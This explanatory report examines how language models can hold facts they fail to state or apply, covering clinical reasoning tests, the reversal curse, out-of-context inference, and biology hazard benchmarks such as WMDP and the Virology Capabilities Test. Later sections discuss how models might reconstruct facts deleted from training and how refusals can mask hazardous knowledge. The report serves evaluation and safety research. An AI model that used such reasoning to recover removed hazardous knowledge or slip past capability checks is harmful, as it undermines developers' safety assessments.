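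| Type of reasoning | What the model has to do | True-or-false statements | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | Distinguish an improvement after treatment from one caused by it | 93% right | 46% right |
| Compositional grounding | Judge a drug, its dose and the patient's condition together | 96% right | 5% right |
| Epistemic verification | Weigh the evidence against what a doctor asserts | 93% right | 24% right |
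| Risk state abstraction | Consider how serious a harm is as well as how common | 86% right | 9% right |

Jullien and colleagues report average scores of 91.8% on the statements and 25% on the main task, although their figures for the individual models average about 21% on the main task. Writing out the reasoning raised scores only from 20% to 23%, whereas it solved most of the problem with two-hop questions. They conclude that the models have the medical knowledge but lack the internal structure to combine it reliably.

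Some of the answers do show a failure to apply a known rule. One report listed the side effects in a drug trial, and the statement about it was that pain at the injection site was the greatest risk to patients. One response accepted this because the pain was the most common side effect, even though some patients had heart attacks. When given a true-or-false statement that a heart attack is a much greater risk, nearly all the models agreed.

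But the scores are suspiciously low. Guessing among three possible answers would get about 33% right, and the models did worse on three of the four types. They also gave the same answer to a question 87% of the time, so they must have consistently favored answers that the key counts as wrong. Jullien and colleagues attribute this to crude rules of thumb, such as ranking risks by how common they are.

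The answer key may be another cause. It lists "contradiction" as the correct answer for causal claims such as the one about the cream. The researchers define a contradiction as a case where the report and the statement can't both be true, but the cream may well have sped up healing, so "left open" fits better. Jullien and colleagues even praise a response that gave this answer for correctly holding back, though it would be wrong under their key. Llama 3.2 3B, by far the smallest model, beat OpenAI's o3 on three of the four types despite knowing fewer of the facts. That is hard to explain if the task measures reasoning, but it would make sense if o3 consistently followed a different convention and Llama answered more erratically.

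Some of the same researchers soon found a way to raise the scores. In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, Jullien, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave four models a separate procedure for each type of reasoning and had them check and correct their answers. Scores rose by as much as 42 points, reaching 98.0% on causal attribution and 81.2% on risk. The procedure for causal attribution included the convention that an unsupported causal claim counts as a contradiction, so some of the gain came from telling the models how the answer key treated such claims. The rest came from helping the models apply rules they already knew. Most of the remaining errors occurred when a model had to identify the question type itself and chose the wrong procedure.

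### Facts that turn up in the reasoning

A model may also mention the right facts while reasoning and still reach the wrong answer. In *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025) looked for this with ICD-Bench, a set of 3,675 multiple-choice questions on 15 categories of disease. They built each question from a chain of two to five linked facts in a medical database, such as that diabetes can lead to kidney disease, which can cause anaemia. A second model then counted how many of the links the first model's written reasoning mentioned.

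The base model, QwQ-32B, mentioned a moderate share of the links on two-hop questions and some three-hop ones, but its accuracy was considerably lower. Both measures fell sharply on longer chains. QwQ-32B was already trained to reason in writing, so a lack of opportunity to reason before answering doesn't explain this failure. After further training on 24,000 similar questions, the model mentioned more of the links and answered more accurately.

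Dedhia and colleagues take this as evidence that the base model can recall facts but can't reason over them. But comparing the two measures directly is misleading. Suppose a model mentions each link 70% of the time, independently, and reasons perfectly whenever it has both links of a two-hop chain. It will have both links for 49% of the questions. If it guesses among four options on the rest, it will get about 62% right overall, which is below its 70% recall despite its perfect reasoning. Dedhia and colleagues chart the comparison without exact figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap this effect explains.

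The extra training may also have taught the model something about the style of the questions, because Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote both the training questions and the test. On four established medical question sets, the trained model scored about 5 points higher than the base model on one, 3 points lower on another, and nearly the same on the other two. Dedhia and colleagues point out that those sets mainly test factual recall, where practice in combining facts would help less.

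### The gap in newer models

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a 2026 repeat of the potemkin test with current reasoning models. Several 2026 studies have tested related abilities. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) is the closest in design. It uses short stories to compare how well models recognize what a character believes with how well they predict what the character will do. For example, a shopper who doesn't know that the bread in a sealed bag is mouldy will probably buy it.

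Llama-3.1-8B recognized the characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, with two options to choose from. When Saxena and colleagues added a reminder to consider the character's mental state, its accuracy rose to 63.2%. Its first score therefore greatly understated what it could do. A solved example raised its score on predicting behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its score on judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. They tested only three fairly small open models, and they caution that an improvement doesn't prove that the model had all the necessary knowledge from the start.

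Larger models had a similar weakness at the start of 2026. In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026), the best models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored about 0.7 when predicting actions from what characters knew, while people scored 0.92. Longer reasoning brought no clear improvement. Unlike the potemkin study, this one includes a human comparison, which shows that the models did not fail because the task is also hard for people. But it covers only one social skill, and much stronger models have come out since.

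Models have quickly become better at applying abstract rules. *ConceptARC at Scale* (November 2026) tested open reasoning models on puzzles that require working out a rule from examples and applying it to new cases. Qwen3-32B got 10.5% right, while the newer and slightly smaller Qwen3.5-27B got 63.5%. Each puzzle had ten test cases. A model that had fully grasped a rule should get all ten right, but the models often got only some of them right.

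The best-supported claim is that a correct definition doesn't guarantee correct use, and that models often fail to apply a rule they would accept if someone stated it. The exact sizes of the 2025 gaps are much less certain, as is the claim that no human would show the same pattern. There is also no good evidence that the failures reflect a permanent limit, given how much scores rose with reminders, procedures and newer models.

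### A test made of definitions

Suppose a baking exam has three questions about overproofed dough, which is dough that has risen for too long. In the first, the model must define the term. In the second, it must say what to do with a dough described as overproofed. In the third, the dough has spent six hours in a warm kitchen and collapses when touched, and the model must give the next step in a recipe that says to let it rise for another hour. Only the third question requires the model to notice for itself that the dough is overproofed. The true-or-false statements in the clinical study resemble the second question because they point out the relevant rule, while the main task resembles the third.

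An exam of the first kind of question tends to overestimate what a model can do by itself. Ordinary textbook problems are better, but they can still overstate a model's ability by presenting cases in a familiar form. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), reasoning models were nearly perfect on problems where everyday reasoning agrees with textbook logic, but their answers matched everyday reasoning much less well where the two diverge.

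Questions of the third kind can lead to the opposite mistake if the evaluator asks them only once, without a hint. A model that misses the overproofed dough may give excellent advice once an experienced baker mentions it. A beginner, in a kitchen or a laboratory, might not know to mention it and might follow the wrong advice. Asking each question with and without the hint would show how much the model's advice depends on the person supplying the hint.

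## Knowledge a model does not state when asked

The models in the previous section could state a rule but failed to apply it. A model can also have a fact but answer a direct question about it wrongly. The fact may still come out when someone words the question differently, or it may affect what the model writes about something else. This is a problem for anyone trying to show that a model lacks a piece of knowledge, because the obvious evidence is a wrong answer.

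Sometimes a model has stored a fact stated in its training text but can't recall it. This is common even in very strong models. A model can also have a fact that no training document states, because it inferred the fact from hints spread over many documents, but this is much less dependable.

### Facts that work in only one direction

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained language models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The models learned these sentences but failed to answer correctly when asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*. This failure is called the **reversal curse**. A model that has learned "A is B" often can't produce A when given B.

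The basic reason is that a language model learns to predict each word from the words before it. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, the sentence "A is B" trains a model to produce B after A, but nothing in it directly trains the model to produce A after B. This doesn't settle whether the model has failed to learn that "son" is the reverse of "father", or has learned this but can't retrieve the father's name from the son's.

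Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, distinguished between these possibilities by training small models on invented families. For the test families, the training text said "A is the father of B" but never that B is the son of A. Answering "Who is the son of A?" requires the model to understand how "father" and "son" are related, but the question goes from A to B, as the training sentence does. With suitable training, the models got more than 95% of these questions right. They did much worse when the question started from B, so they had learned what "son" means and had difficulty only with recalling the fact from B to A.

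The models could also reverse a sentence in the prompt. When the prompt contained "A is the father of B", with names that had never appeared in training, the best models completed "B is the son of" correctly about 95% of the time. The curse therefore affects facts learned in training far more than facts given in the prompt.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a precise version of the failure for a very simple one-layer network. Suppose the network learns who each wife's husband is, including that Alice's husband is Bob. When asked for Bob's wife, it gives every wife exactly the same score, so it can pick Alice only by chance.

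The paper's remedy is to add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about who is married to whom. A small grid that leaves out the relation words shows roughly why this works. A 1 means the network has a strong link from the person in the question to the person in the answer.

| | Answer: Alice | Answer: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Question about Alice | 1 ("The name of Alice is Alice") | 1 ("Alice's husband is Bob") |
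| Question about Bob | No training sentence | 1 ("The name of Bob is Bob") |

In this network, training tends towards the simplest grid that fits the data. The measure of simplicity is the nuclear norm, which is small when the rows of a grid resemble each other. With three 1s in place, the simplest way to fill the last cell is with another 1, because that makes the two rows identical. Without the two sentences about names, the simplest grid leaves that cell empty.

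The remedy raised the success rate of a real model with a billion parameters from near zero to 50%. Ma and colleagues suggest sentence forms such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which comes close to practising the reversed question. But no sentence links Bob's name to Alice's in that order, so the result shows that a model can sometimes recall a fact in reverse without direct training in that direction.

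A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions may have learned each direction separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that hide some of the words in a passage and make the model fill them in. On invented celebrities, an older type of model trained this way answered 86.4% of reversed questions correctly, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, answered 45.0%. Models given ordinary training answered almost none correctly, even though they had seen other facts stated in both directions. But the fill-in methods failed completely if the model never had to fill in the name that came first in the sentence.

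Even in the successful models, the representation of a fact was far from that of its reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for a standard step leading from any fact to its reverse and found none, although they could only have detected a fairly simple one. They conclude that the models probably store a fact and its reverse as separate entries.

The more modest interpretation of the multiple-choice results from Calderon and colleagues is that a model given "Oasis" as an option retrieves where Oasis first played. Separate entries fit this interpretation. Under either interpretation, a list of options can reveal knowledge that an open question does not.

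### Five profiles of a fact

Reversed questions are part of a wider pattern that Calderon and colleagues measured with WikiProfile, which has ten questions for each of 2,150 facts. Two test encoding, four test recall, and four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions. Thirteen models answered every question eight times with written reasoning and eight times without it, and another model graded the roughly 4.5 million answers.

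The grade of a question, g(q), is the share of the clearly right or wrong answers that were right. Calderon and colleagues then define two terms:

- A model **encodes** a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for *at least one* of the two encoding prompts.
- A model **knows** a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for *all four* recall questions.

One encoding prompt asks the model to continue the source article, and the other gives much the same text but ends with a direct question. Success on either prompt is enough to show that the fact is stored, but the model must answer all four questions correctly to count as knowing it, because someone who knows a fact should be able to give it however the question is put.

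Every fact then has one of five profiles for a given model.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without reasoning? | Known with reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

(Models almost never knew a fact immediately without encoding it. This happened in fewer than 0.5% of cases, which Calderon and colleagues put down to noise.)

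As the first section described, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly all the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third without reasoning. They had therefore encoded at least four in five of the facts they could not reliably recall without reasoning. Even with reasoning, they did not know 11–12% of all the facts.

Making a model larger improves storage more than recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model failed to store fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Recall failures, in which a model had stored a fact but couldn't recall it, rose as the models grew, to a peak of 40% without reasoning and 33% with it.

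Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it could immediately recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. By contrast, rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. Specialist technical facts tend to be rare, so direct questions will probably miss more of them than of general-knowledge facts.

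Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question. It will pass at least one of two encoding questions 99% of the time, but all four recall questions only 66% of the time. It would seem to have a serious recall problem even though it does equally well on both kinds of question. The same effect would exaggerate the difference between rare and popular facts. Grading each question on eight answers reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

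However, the definitions can't explain everything. GPT-5 did worse on reversed questions than on forward ones, although the same rule applied to both. The encoding prompts also gave the models a median of 100 words of the original article, which plausibly helped them a great deal. This context could sometimes let a model guess the answer, but Calderon and colleagues had filtered out facts that seemed guessable.

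### How reasoning and training bring facts out

In the models trained to reason, written reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but didn't know directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. This difference suggests that reasoning usually helps models retrieve facts they have already encoded. If it mainly helped them work out answers or make better guesses, the two figures should be closer together.

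The gains were largest where immediate recall was worst. Reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on forward ones, which narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. The models' answers also became more consistent, so the gains weren't just chance hits from more varied guesses.

Reasoning helps models answer questions that they miss even after many attempts without it. Gekhman and colleagues let models answer each question up to 100 times and counted the questions they got right at least once. Scores were still higher with reasoning, in some cases nearly double. Reasoning also helped about as much with simple questions as with those labelled as needing several steps, which is further evidence that the models were not mainly breaking the questions into parts.

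Further training can also improve immediate recall. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used this method to train three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions immediately, with a reward for each correct answer. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training questions.

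On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30% to 46%, OLMo 2 7B from 23% to 37%, and Qwen2.5 7B from 21% to 34%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers helped much less, and Llama's score fell slightly. This makes it unlikely that the models had merely learned the expected style of answer.

To see where the new correct answers came from, Yang and colleagues looked at questions that the models had got wrong before the training. They had sampled 128 answers to each question from the untrained models. The more often the correct answer appeared in those samples, the more likely the trained model was to give it.

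| Correct answers among 128 tries before training | Questions answered correctly after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | About 52% |
| 65 or more | About 84% |

After reinforcement learning, the models often did as well in one or two tries as they had in 16 or 32 before. But even before this training, they could usually recall the same facts when given 256 tries. The training therefore made them reliably give correct answers that they had rarely given before, and taught them few or no new facts.

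It didn't help on SimpleQA, a much harder set of questions, where all three models scored about 4–5% before and after. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* reports a similar pattern for a model that reasoned before answering. Reinforcement learning raised its score on the trivia set TriviaQA from 60.1% to 70.0%, but on SimpleQA only from 3.5% to 4.1%, a gain that could be due to chance. This kind of training can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes gives it.

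A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, and a wrong immediate answer to a single question is weaker still. The evidence is stronger if the model also fails when it reasons in writing, is asked the question in both directions, gets many attempts and has the original context. It is never conclusive, because models stated some facts after training that they had not stated once in 128 earlier tries. But strong models had almost certainly seen most of the facts in WikiProfile. A model may be much less likely to have stored a fact it gets wrong if the developer kept that knowledge out of the training text.

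### Facts that no document states

A model may still learn a fact that was kept out of its training text if the rest of the text implies it. **Out-of-context reasoning** means drawing a conclusion from training data when neither the prompt nor any single training document states that conclusion. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines it slightly more broadly, to include immediate answers to two-hop questions. In the more surprising, inductive kind, the model sees many separate observations during training and can then draw on a fact that would explain them all.

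The main demonstration is *Connecting the Dots*, by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and five places with code names such as "City 50337". One training example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. City 50337 was Paris, but no document said so, and every known city was at least 2,000 km from it. A person could locate it by drawing a circle around each known city on a map and seeing where the circles cross. The model had to do something equivalent during training, because the test prompts contained no distances and did not let it reason in writing before answering.

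Some of Treutlein and colleagues' test questions asked for the inferred fact, which was the city the code name stood for. GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time on average. Other questions relied on the fact without asking for it. One asked what people commonly eat in City 50337, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, and the model gave the right food an average probability of 57%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a model is very unlikely to name the right city by luck but will sometimes guess the right food from a short list.

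The same distinction applies to the other tasks. These are GPT-3.5's results on three of them.

| Hidden information | When the question asked for it | When the question needed it |
|---|---|---|
| A simple function, such as adding 14, learned from inputs and outputs | Could write a definition of most of the functions, but had trouble with more complex ones | When combining two functions, beat the baseline by 6 points for applying one after the other and 20 for adding or subtracting |
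| Two functions that take turns producing the outputs, with no names | Picked out the right pair more often than chance, but usually failed | Could state the larger or smaller of the two possible outputs |
| Variables equal to 0 or 1, learned from whether sums of them were odd or even | Gave the right value an average probability of 80% | Could use the values in several other tasks |

The baselines measured how often the model gave the same answers about the wrong code names. For the function-combining task, Treutlein and colleagues also gave the model practice with other functions, so that task was not a pure test of whether the model could use what it had inferred.

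A fifth task shows how a model can hold information that it can't state reliably. Models learned about biased coins from the results of individual flips. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, requires combining at least 122 flips. Models were not very accurate when asked for a coin's bias, but those trained on the 80% coin gave "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. Treutlein and colleagues used these probabilities to identify the correct coin for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4.

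The researchers compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on every task except the one with named functions, which would have cost too much, and GPT-4 did better on all four. They also repeated the task about odd and even sums with Llama 3. When they put up to 200 of the training documents into GPT-3.5's prompt, it did worse than after fine-tuning and essentially failed on three tasks. This suggests the model made the inference during training, since it couldn't do so from documents in the prompt. But the prompt held far fewer documents than were used in fine-tuning, and the model wasn't allowed to reason in writing, which would probably have helped.

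### Why the inference is unreliable

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that the inference is simpler than it looks. They repeated the tasks with cities and named functions on Gemma 3 12B, and could produce the effect by adding one learned list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal representation of the code name, without changing anything else. On their account, the model already has a representation of the concept, connected to everything it has learned about that concept, and training moves the code name's representation towards it.

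If this is right, learning that City 50337 is Paris is more like recognition than discovery. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there. It also learned functions such as x + 883, which can't have appeared often in its training data, but these are still additions. None of these experiments shows a model inferring a fact from concepts it didn't already have. The explanation is also incomplete. The learned steering vectors looked very different from the obvious one, the difference between the representations of the real name and the code name, and they varied between training runs.

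The result also depends on the details of training. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers, the model learned to predict the distances and outputs but almost completely failed to identify the cities or functions. When they fine-tuned just one layer, the model did well on a function and had some success with the cities. They suspect that training all the layers made the model fit the training examples too closely. A developer could get either result from the same documents without intending to.

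Models are also inconsistent at inferring in the other direction, from an observation to its explanation. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training material described these behaviours but contained no examples of them. The researchers then put examples of one chatbot's replies into the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

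GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time with no example replies, and at least 84% of the time after one or more replies in German. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and was less likely to say "Axolotl" after seeing replies full of vowels. GPT-4o mini failed to identify any of the three.

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies in which more and more words began with vowels. A version that had read the chatbot descriptions used as many such words, proportionally, after four rounds as an ordinary version did after seven. Its tendency to call itself Axolotl rose for two rounds and then fell, and by the sixth it was lower than at the start. The description had apparently helped the model learn the behaviour, although asking the model its name would no longer have revealed this. The researchers suggest that the model may have been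 forgetting its earlier training. They could run this experiment with only one chatbot.

Some conclusions that models draw in this way are false. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that the same mechanism produces both sound inferences and invented facts, and they confirmed this in five models. A model that learns that one resident of Japan speaks Japanese may conclude that another resident does too. But it may also link concepts that have no causal connection and reach a false conclusion. So neither an evaluator nor a person who relies on an inferred "fact" can assume that it is correct.

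Later work has mostly extended the idea instead of repeating the original tests. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes several examples. A model that had learned to write insecure code could say that its code was insecure, and a model trained to use 19th-century names for birds behaved more generally as if it were living in the 19th century. These cases are about a model's own behaviour, not hidden facts about the world. The inductive studies on Evans's March 2026 reading list all date from 2024 or 2025, and there seems to be no published repeat of the city experiment on the much stronger models of 2026. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that newer models would do better still, but this is only one comparison.

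So far, the effect is moderate in the best cases and often absent. Even the successful city experiment used about 5,000 consistent documents for each city, all about the same kind of measurement. Ordinary training text is messier, and hints about a particular fact may be few and scattered. Treutlein and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models of the time were unlikely to show the ability in situations that matter for safety, because those situations would require much more complex inferences. They also noted that the variety of ordinary training text might make such inferences easier.

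A model may therefore be able to infer a fact even if every explicit statement of it is deleted from the training data. Suppose a developer removes every sentence that says Oasis first played at the Boardwalk. The remaining text might still include a diary with the date of the band's first gig and a Boardwalk poster listing who played that night. A model might connect the two during training, although the evidence suggests that it usually wouldn't from just two documents. But a model that can write out its reasoning only has to recall the date and the poster, and can connect them while answering.

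WikiProfile gives some idea of how often this happens. After reasoning, models could give 5–20% of the facts that the test had classed as unencoded. These may include facts the models worked out from others, good guesses, and encoded facts that the test had missed. Written reasoning is probably the greater concern for a developer who deletes statements, because it relies on something current models do well and may need only two surviving documents instead of thousands.

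## What dangerous-knowledge tests measure

Researchers have published several sets of questions that anyone can use to test a model for dangerous knowledge. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides the biology tests into those that measure what a model knows and those that measure how well it handles research tasks. Research tasks vary a lot, so the table splits them further and gives an example about bread for each kind.

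| What the model has to do | Public test | A similar question about bread |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize a fact | WMDP | Which of these four temperatures kills yeast? |
| Spot an error in a written procedure | ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench | Someone has changed one step of this recipe. Which one? |
| Troubleshoot | Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | A baker followed the recipe, but the loaf has a large gap under the crust. What probably went wrong? |
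| Carry out a task | ABC-Bench | Program this bread machine to make a rye loaf. |

WMDP is mainly a test of recognition. The other tests require use, although LAB-Bench still offers a list of answers to choose from.

### How WMDP stands in for hazardous knowledge

Li, Pan and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), because existing tests covered only a few scenarios and were private, so outside researchers couldn't use them to study how to reduce the risk. The first release had 4,157 four-option questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The later version has 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

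A public list of dangerous questions could help an attacker, so WMDP uses less dangerous ones as a proxy. Li and colleagues sort knowledge by how hazardous it is, from textbook facts, such as that mitochondria power the cell, to instructions for a weapon. WMDP tests knowledge between these extremes that comes before the hazardous kind, is closely related to it or forms part of it. Similarly, someone testing whether a person could make croissants, without giving away the recipe, might ask about plain bread dough (which comes first), puff pastry (which is closely related) and folding butter into dough (which is part of the process).

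Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They first set out the stages an attacker would go through, then asked what the attacker might need to know. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question for quality. Experts also flagged questions that seemed too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues removed them. Two more specialists checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers helped check the whole set against US export controls.

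The filtering also let Li and colleagues test the proxy, because they could still privately give models the 122 sensitive biology questions they had removed. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, did about as well on these as on the public biology questions before unlearning, and about equally badly on both afterward. This is good evidence that the public questions can stand in for the removed ones. But both sets contain multiple-choice questions from the same project, so the result shows only that one recognition score predicts another. Li and colleagues also write that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use, but this experiment didn't measure that.

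The standard way of scoring WMDP gives the model no chance to reason in writing. The evaluator shows it a question with four options and checks which of the letters A to D it considers most probable. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among the four options on the rest, then

score = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (score − 0.25)/0.75.

Yi-34B scored 76.3% on biology, which would mean it knew about 68% of the answers if it guessed randomly among four options on the rest. This estimate is crude, since a model that can rule out two options will guess right half the time.

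WMDP also tests some knowledge that isn't dangerous. In Easley and Farquhar (2025), *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, human raters judged 20 of a sample of 128 cybersecurity questions harmless, including one about which command changes a file's permissions and another about which command compresses files. Easley and Farquhar, who were testing an unlearning method, estimated that a model that had lost only its dangerous knowledge should score 30–37%, depending on how many of the harmless questions it gets right, instead of the 25% expected from guessing.

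When scores are low, the harmless questions can make a large difference to the estimate of what a model knows. Zephyr-7B scored 42.9% on the cybersecurity questions, so by the formula it knew about 24% of the answers. If 20 in every 128 questions were harmless and the model knew all of those, it knew only about 10% of the dangerous ones. That assumption is extreme, and the sample is small enough that the true share of harmless questions could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 23%. The check didn't cover biology or chemistry.

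The cybersecurity questions also differ from the others because nearly half of those in the first release (1,090 of 2,225) gave the model program code or network data to interpret. A model can't answer these just by recognizing a fact. It also has the most to gain on them from working through the material in writing, so scoring only immediate answers probably underestimates its ability most on these questions.

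Researchers still rely on WMDP to measure unlearning, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026). Tests of practical work have largely replaced it for measuring what the strongest models can do.

### Errors on paper and problems in the laboratory

The research organization FutureHouse designed LAB-Bench to test whether models could be useful assistants to biologists. Its multiple-choice questions cover tasks such as reading figures, working with genetic sequences and planning experiments. Developers use parts of it in their risk assessments, although, as Marshall and colleagues note, it measures scientific usefulness and not specifically risk.

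In ProtocolQA, one part of the test, the model must find errors that were added to published laboratory procedures. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research organization Epoch AI, doubt that these artificial errors resemble the mistakes people make in practice. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure. Similarly, a novice baker usually has a correct recipe but can still ruin the loaf by misjudging the dough.

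The Virology Capabilities Test gets closer to this situation. The biosecurity organization SecureBio designed it to measure how well a model can troubleshoot practical virology work, often with images as well as text. The questions draw on experience that specialists gain in the laboratory, and the writers tried to choose ones whose answers aren't on the internet. Expert virologists who could search the web averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the best model in the original study scored 43.8%. These scores aren't comparable with the 25% that guessing earns on WMDP, because the format isn't a simple choice among four options.

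Ho and Berg consider this test much more informative about risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, and a model that scores twice as high as specialists clearly knows more than textbook facts. But a written question can test only the part of tacit knowledge that someone has put into words. Its writer has also already noticed what went wrong and decided which details to mention, as in the exam question that calls the dough "overproofed".

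Developers don't always use the whole test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places Beam among the best performers on the VCT, but only on the questions without images. That leaves out 172 of the 279 questions, or 62%. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions, so they don't seem to be easier for people than the full set. Still, someone with a failed experiment often has to interpret what they see, and a text-only score is little evidence of whether a model can help with that. The report describes its result as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a biological attack from beginning to end.

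### How reassuring is a low score?

Ho and Berg examined how eight AI companies tested for biological risk. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They argue that a low score on such tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because the questions leave out much of what makes real laboratory work difficult. They also found that models quickly approach the maximum score, after which a test can no longer distinguish between strong models. By June 2025 this had largely happened to WMDP and LAB-Bench, but not to the VCT.

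There are good reasons to think high scores are ambiguous. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high WMDP score might be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps needed to make a weapon. The clinical models that Jullien and colleagues tested accepted the right medical rules but failed to apply them. A model may also pick the right option by a shortcut, such as ruling out options that look implausible.

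A model can have a fact and still answer a question about it wrongly, so a low WMDP score might reflect the way the evaluator asked. This qualifies Li and colleagues' claim that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker.

Multiple choice reduces this problem, because a list of options can help a model recall a fact that it fails to recall when asked an open question. A low score on WMDP is therefore more reassuring than a low score on open questions about the same facts. But it isn't conclusive, because a model that fails in one format may still succeed in another.

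Requiring an immediate answer makes the problem worse. On the open questions in WikiProfile, strong models failed to recall two to three times as many facts when they answered immediately as when they could reason first. The ratio may differ for multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, but requiring immediate answers would probably still increase recall failures.

A model may also refuse to answer. BioTIER measures this separately, with 398 prompts that a model should refuse when they come from the general public and 144 that it should answer. Refusals have little to do with what a model knows. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable's safeguards block some biology and cybersecurity tasks, so it could score lower than Mythos on a test of hazardous knowledge without knowing any less.

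Finally, a low average score can hide thorough knowledge of one subject. Suppose a baking test has ten four-option questions on each of ten subjects. A model that knows everything about sourdough and guesses on the rest will get about 32.5% right, close to the 25% expected from guessing alone, but it would still give excellent advice on sourdough.

A low score is reassuring if the model had room to reason, faced the same facts in several formats, wasn't refusing and did badly on every subject. Few published scores meet all these conditions. This hardly matters now for the leading models, which no longer score low, but it matters a great deal for small models and for those from which a developer has tried to remove knowledge, since the developer hopes to see a low score.

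### Which tests decide what developers do

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 concerns whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known type of weapon. CB-2 concerns new types of weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1 ...* (2026), an independent assessment, explains that for CB-2 Anthropic asks whether the model could replace the extremely specialized expertise that a well-resourced team would need.

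Recall is a small part of the tests behind these judgements. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025) lists a wide range of tests, which fall roughly into these groups.

| Test | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|
| Questions on knowledge related to biological weapons | Recall or recognition |
| LAB-Bench | Use, in multiple-choice form |
| Virology questions with images, and longer virology tasks | Use |
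| Design and computing tasks in biology | Use, with the model doing the work |
| Red-teaming, in which experts probe the model for dangerous abilities | Use, as judged by specialists |
| Planning trials | What people can achieve with the model |

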